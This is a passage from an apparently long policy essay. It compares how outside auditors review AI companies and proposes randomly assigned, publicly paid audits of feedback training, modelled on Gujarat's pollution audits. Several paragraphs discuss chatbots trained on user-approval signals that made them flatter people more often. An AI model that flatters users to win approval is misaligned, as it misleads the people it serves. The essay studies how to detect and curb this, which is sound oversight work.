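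Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access that extends to source code. These powers are much closer to those of Gujarat's regulator, because a public authority can choose the expert and doesn't need the company's invitation. The Commission could use them to check whether a company complies with the Act or to investigate serious risks, but it has no general mandate to check whether a chatbot follows its maker's published values.

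California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. They must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must state how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe the nature of the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor's private findings could matter in court.

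The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Anthropic describes one commitment as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

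| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | METR's donors | Internal tools and much non-public data | METR, but Anthropic can redact evidence |
| British and American institutes | Governments | Taxpayers | Mostly models, shortly before release | The institutes, within their agreements with companies |
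| EU code of practice | The company | Usually the company | What it needs to test for serious risks | The company reports to the AI Office and may publish a summary |
| SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | Usually the company | Whatever the company provides | The company, which must state how far outsiders took part |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Probably depends on the contract | Probably depends on the contract |

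In most of these arrangements, the company still picks its own reviewer, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The accord also has the company hire its auditor, the approach that worked worst in Gujarat. The accord could still work better than Gujarat's old audits if the government publishes demanding standards and someone re-checks the auditors' work. None of the five arrangements specifically requires anyone to inspect rating guidelines or reward weights.

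### Objections to outside audits

Companies can reasonably argue that audits put trade secrets at risk, because the mixture of signals in a reward helps make one chatbot better than another, and an evaluator who visits several companies could carry ideas between them. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the records on its own premises, as Anthropic does, and letting the auditor take away only its findings. It would be enough for the public to know that a signal based on user approval roughly quadrupled how often the model flattered people, without knowing the exact weight on every signal.

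Cost is a weaker objection for most of the work. An auditor could ask 400 people to judge five pairs of answers each. At 15 minutes a pair and $21 an hour, the top starting pay for raters at Google's contractor, wages would come to about $10,500. Training a second version of a large model costs far more, so an auditor should do it only for a serious dispute, and on a smaller model if possible. These sums would be trivial for OpenAI but could hurt a small start-up, which is a reason to begin with the largest companies.

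There are too few qualified auditors for catastrophic risks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never intended to claim it had audited anything.

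Feedback training should be easier to audit. Checking whether a company loosened a guideline after subscriptions fell takes someone who can read documents and data, and re-rating a sample of answers is ordinary survey research. Financial auditors, statisticians and former annotators could do much of this, with one or two engineers to inspect the reward. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, says of METR's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If only one small group of friends knew how to perform an audit, it would be hard for anyone else to check.

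Companies may also use an audit as advertising. A firm could invite reviewers to examine weapons risks and then tell a government that outsiders had approved its "values". Gyges says that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. That reading is too harsh, because METR has published disagreements, and a company that wanted only an endorsement could have picked a more agreeable evaluator. But the danger is real, and an auditor can limit it by refusing to award a pass or a seal. The auditor should also state on the first page of its report what it examined and what it didn't, and be free to correct the company in public.

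The last objection is that an auditor has no authority to decide what a chatbot should value. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so an auditor who enforced its own idea of the good would replace one unelected judge with another. The auditor can mostly avoid this by holding the company to its published aim. If the company promised candour, the auditor has to check whether the training rewards candour, but doesn't have to decide whether candour is valuable. Someone must still judge whether a given reply was candid. A representative panel can do that, and the auditor should publish how much the panel's members disagreed.

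This also means that an audit can't fix a bad aim. A company that openly promised only "engagement" could pass with excellent marks.

### A design for auditing feedback training

A workable audit would combine Gujarat's incentives with access to the records of feedback training. It would start before the company trained anything.

**Choosing and paying auditors.** Large AI companies pay into a fund that a public body runs. The body keeps a list of qualified auditors, assigns one to each company at random for a fixed term, and pays the auditor a fee set in advance. It excludes anyone who recently worked for the company, owns its shares or sells its products. The company can challenge an assignment for a stated conflict of interest, but can't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

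Whenever the company changes a guideline, a gold label or a reward weight, it stores the new version with the date and reason. It sends the public body a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The public body never sees the contents, so trade secrets stay private, but the company can't alter its records undetected after a scandal. It could still omit a record, so the auditor should compare the files with the code that ran and interview the people who ran it.

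To re-check the ratings, the auditor draws a random sample of answer pairs from the training data, plus some extra pairs in which candour conflicts with pleasing the user. New annotators judge them using the company's published aim, without seeing its internal guidelines or gold labels. With 400 people judging a pair, the margin of error on their verdict is about five percentage points. If 94% of the annotators the company had corrected approved of the companion chatbot's lonely reply, but only 40% of the new ones do, the company should explain the difference.

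The auditor then reads the reason for each disputed gold label and, where the question is factual, asks a relevant expert.

**Testing the reward.** The auditor removes one signal at a time and recalculates the scores of the sampled answers. The auditor then has to estimate how often the model would give each answer, using the company's value of β and the gap between the scores. Counting only the pairs in which a different answer now scores higher would miss effects like the one in the earlier café example, where a small weight on approval made flattery much more common without changing which answer scored higher.

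If the estimate suggests a real problem, the company trains two versions of the model that differ only in the disputed signal, and evaluators who don't know which is which judge how candid each one is. The evaluators should include many kinds of user, since a model can learn to flatter only the few people who reward it.

The auditor compares the version the company released with those it rejected, considering candour, ability and usage together. It reads staff objections and talks privately to the people who raised them. In OpenAI's case, this would have meant reading the Slack messages about HH and checking whether a less flattering candidate had done nearly as well as HH.

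The auditor writes the report and decides its conclusions. The company can ask the auditor to remove details that would help attackers or reveal a valuable trade secret, but the public body settles any dispute. The auditor states in the report what is missing and whether a conclusion depends on it. Neither the company nor the auditor can end the audit without announcing it.

A second auditor repeats a random fifth of the work without notice, and part of the first auditor's pay depends on the result. Someone must also be able to act on a bad finding. For example, the public body could order the company to correct its public claims or to hold back an update until it has removed the signal.

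| Part of the design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay, re-checks and pay for accuracy | Tested together in Gujarat, on pollution audits |
| Access to internal staff and data | METR has used it at Anthropic, for catastrophic risks |
| Disclosure of important redactions | METR has practised it, with the company deciding what to redact |
| Independent settlement of redaction disputes | Proposal |
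| Fingerprints of training records | Proposal; the technique is standard, but this use is not |
| Re-rating by annotators who haven't seen the gold labels | Proposal |
| Removing a reward signal and retraining | Proposal as an audit; researchers have run similar experiments on small models |
| Power to correct claims or delay an update | Proposal; Gujarat's regulator had stronger powers over plants |

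There are too few AI companies to divide into two useful groups, so nobody could repeat the Gujarat experiment on them in the same form. But each company updates its models many times a year. The public body could announce that it will fully audit a random fifth of those updates, and choose which ones only after training is finished. To learn whether the audits change anything, it could start with a few randomly chosen companies and add the others later, and have independent annotators measure flattery in every company's updates before and after the audits begin.
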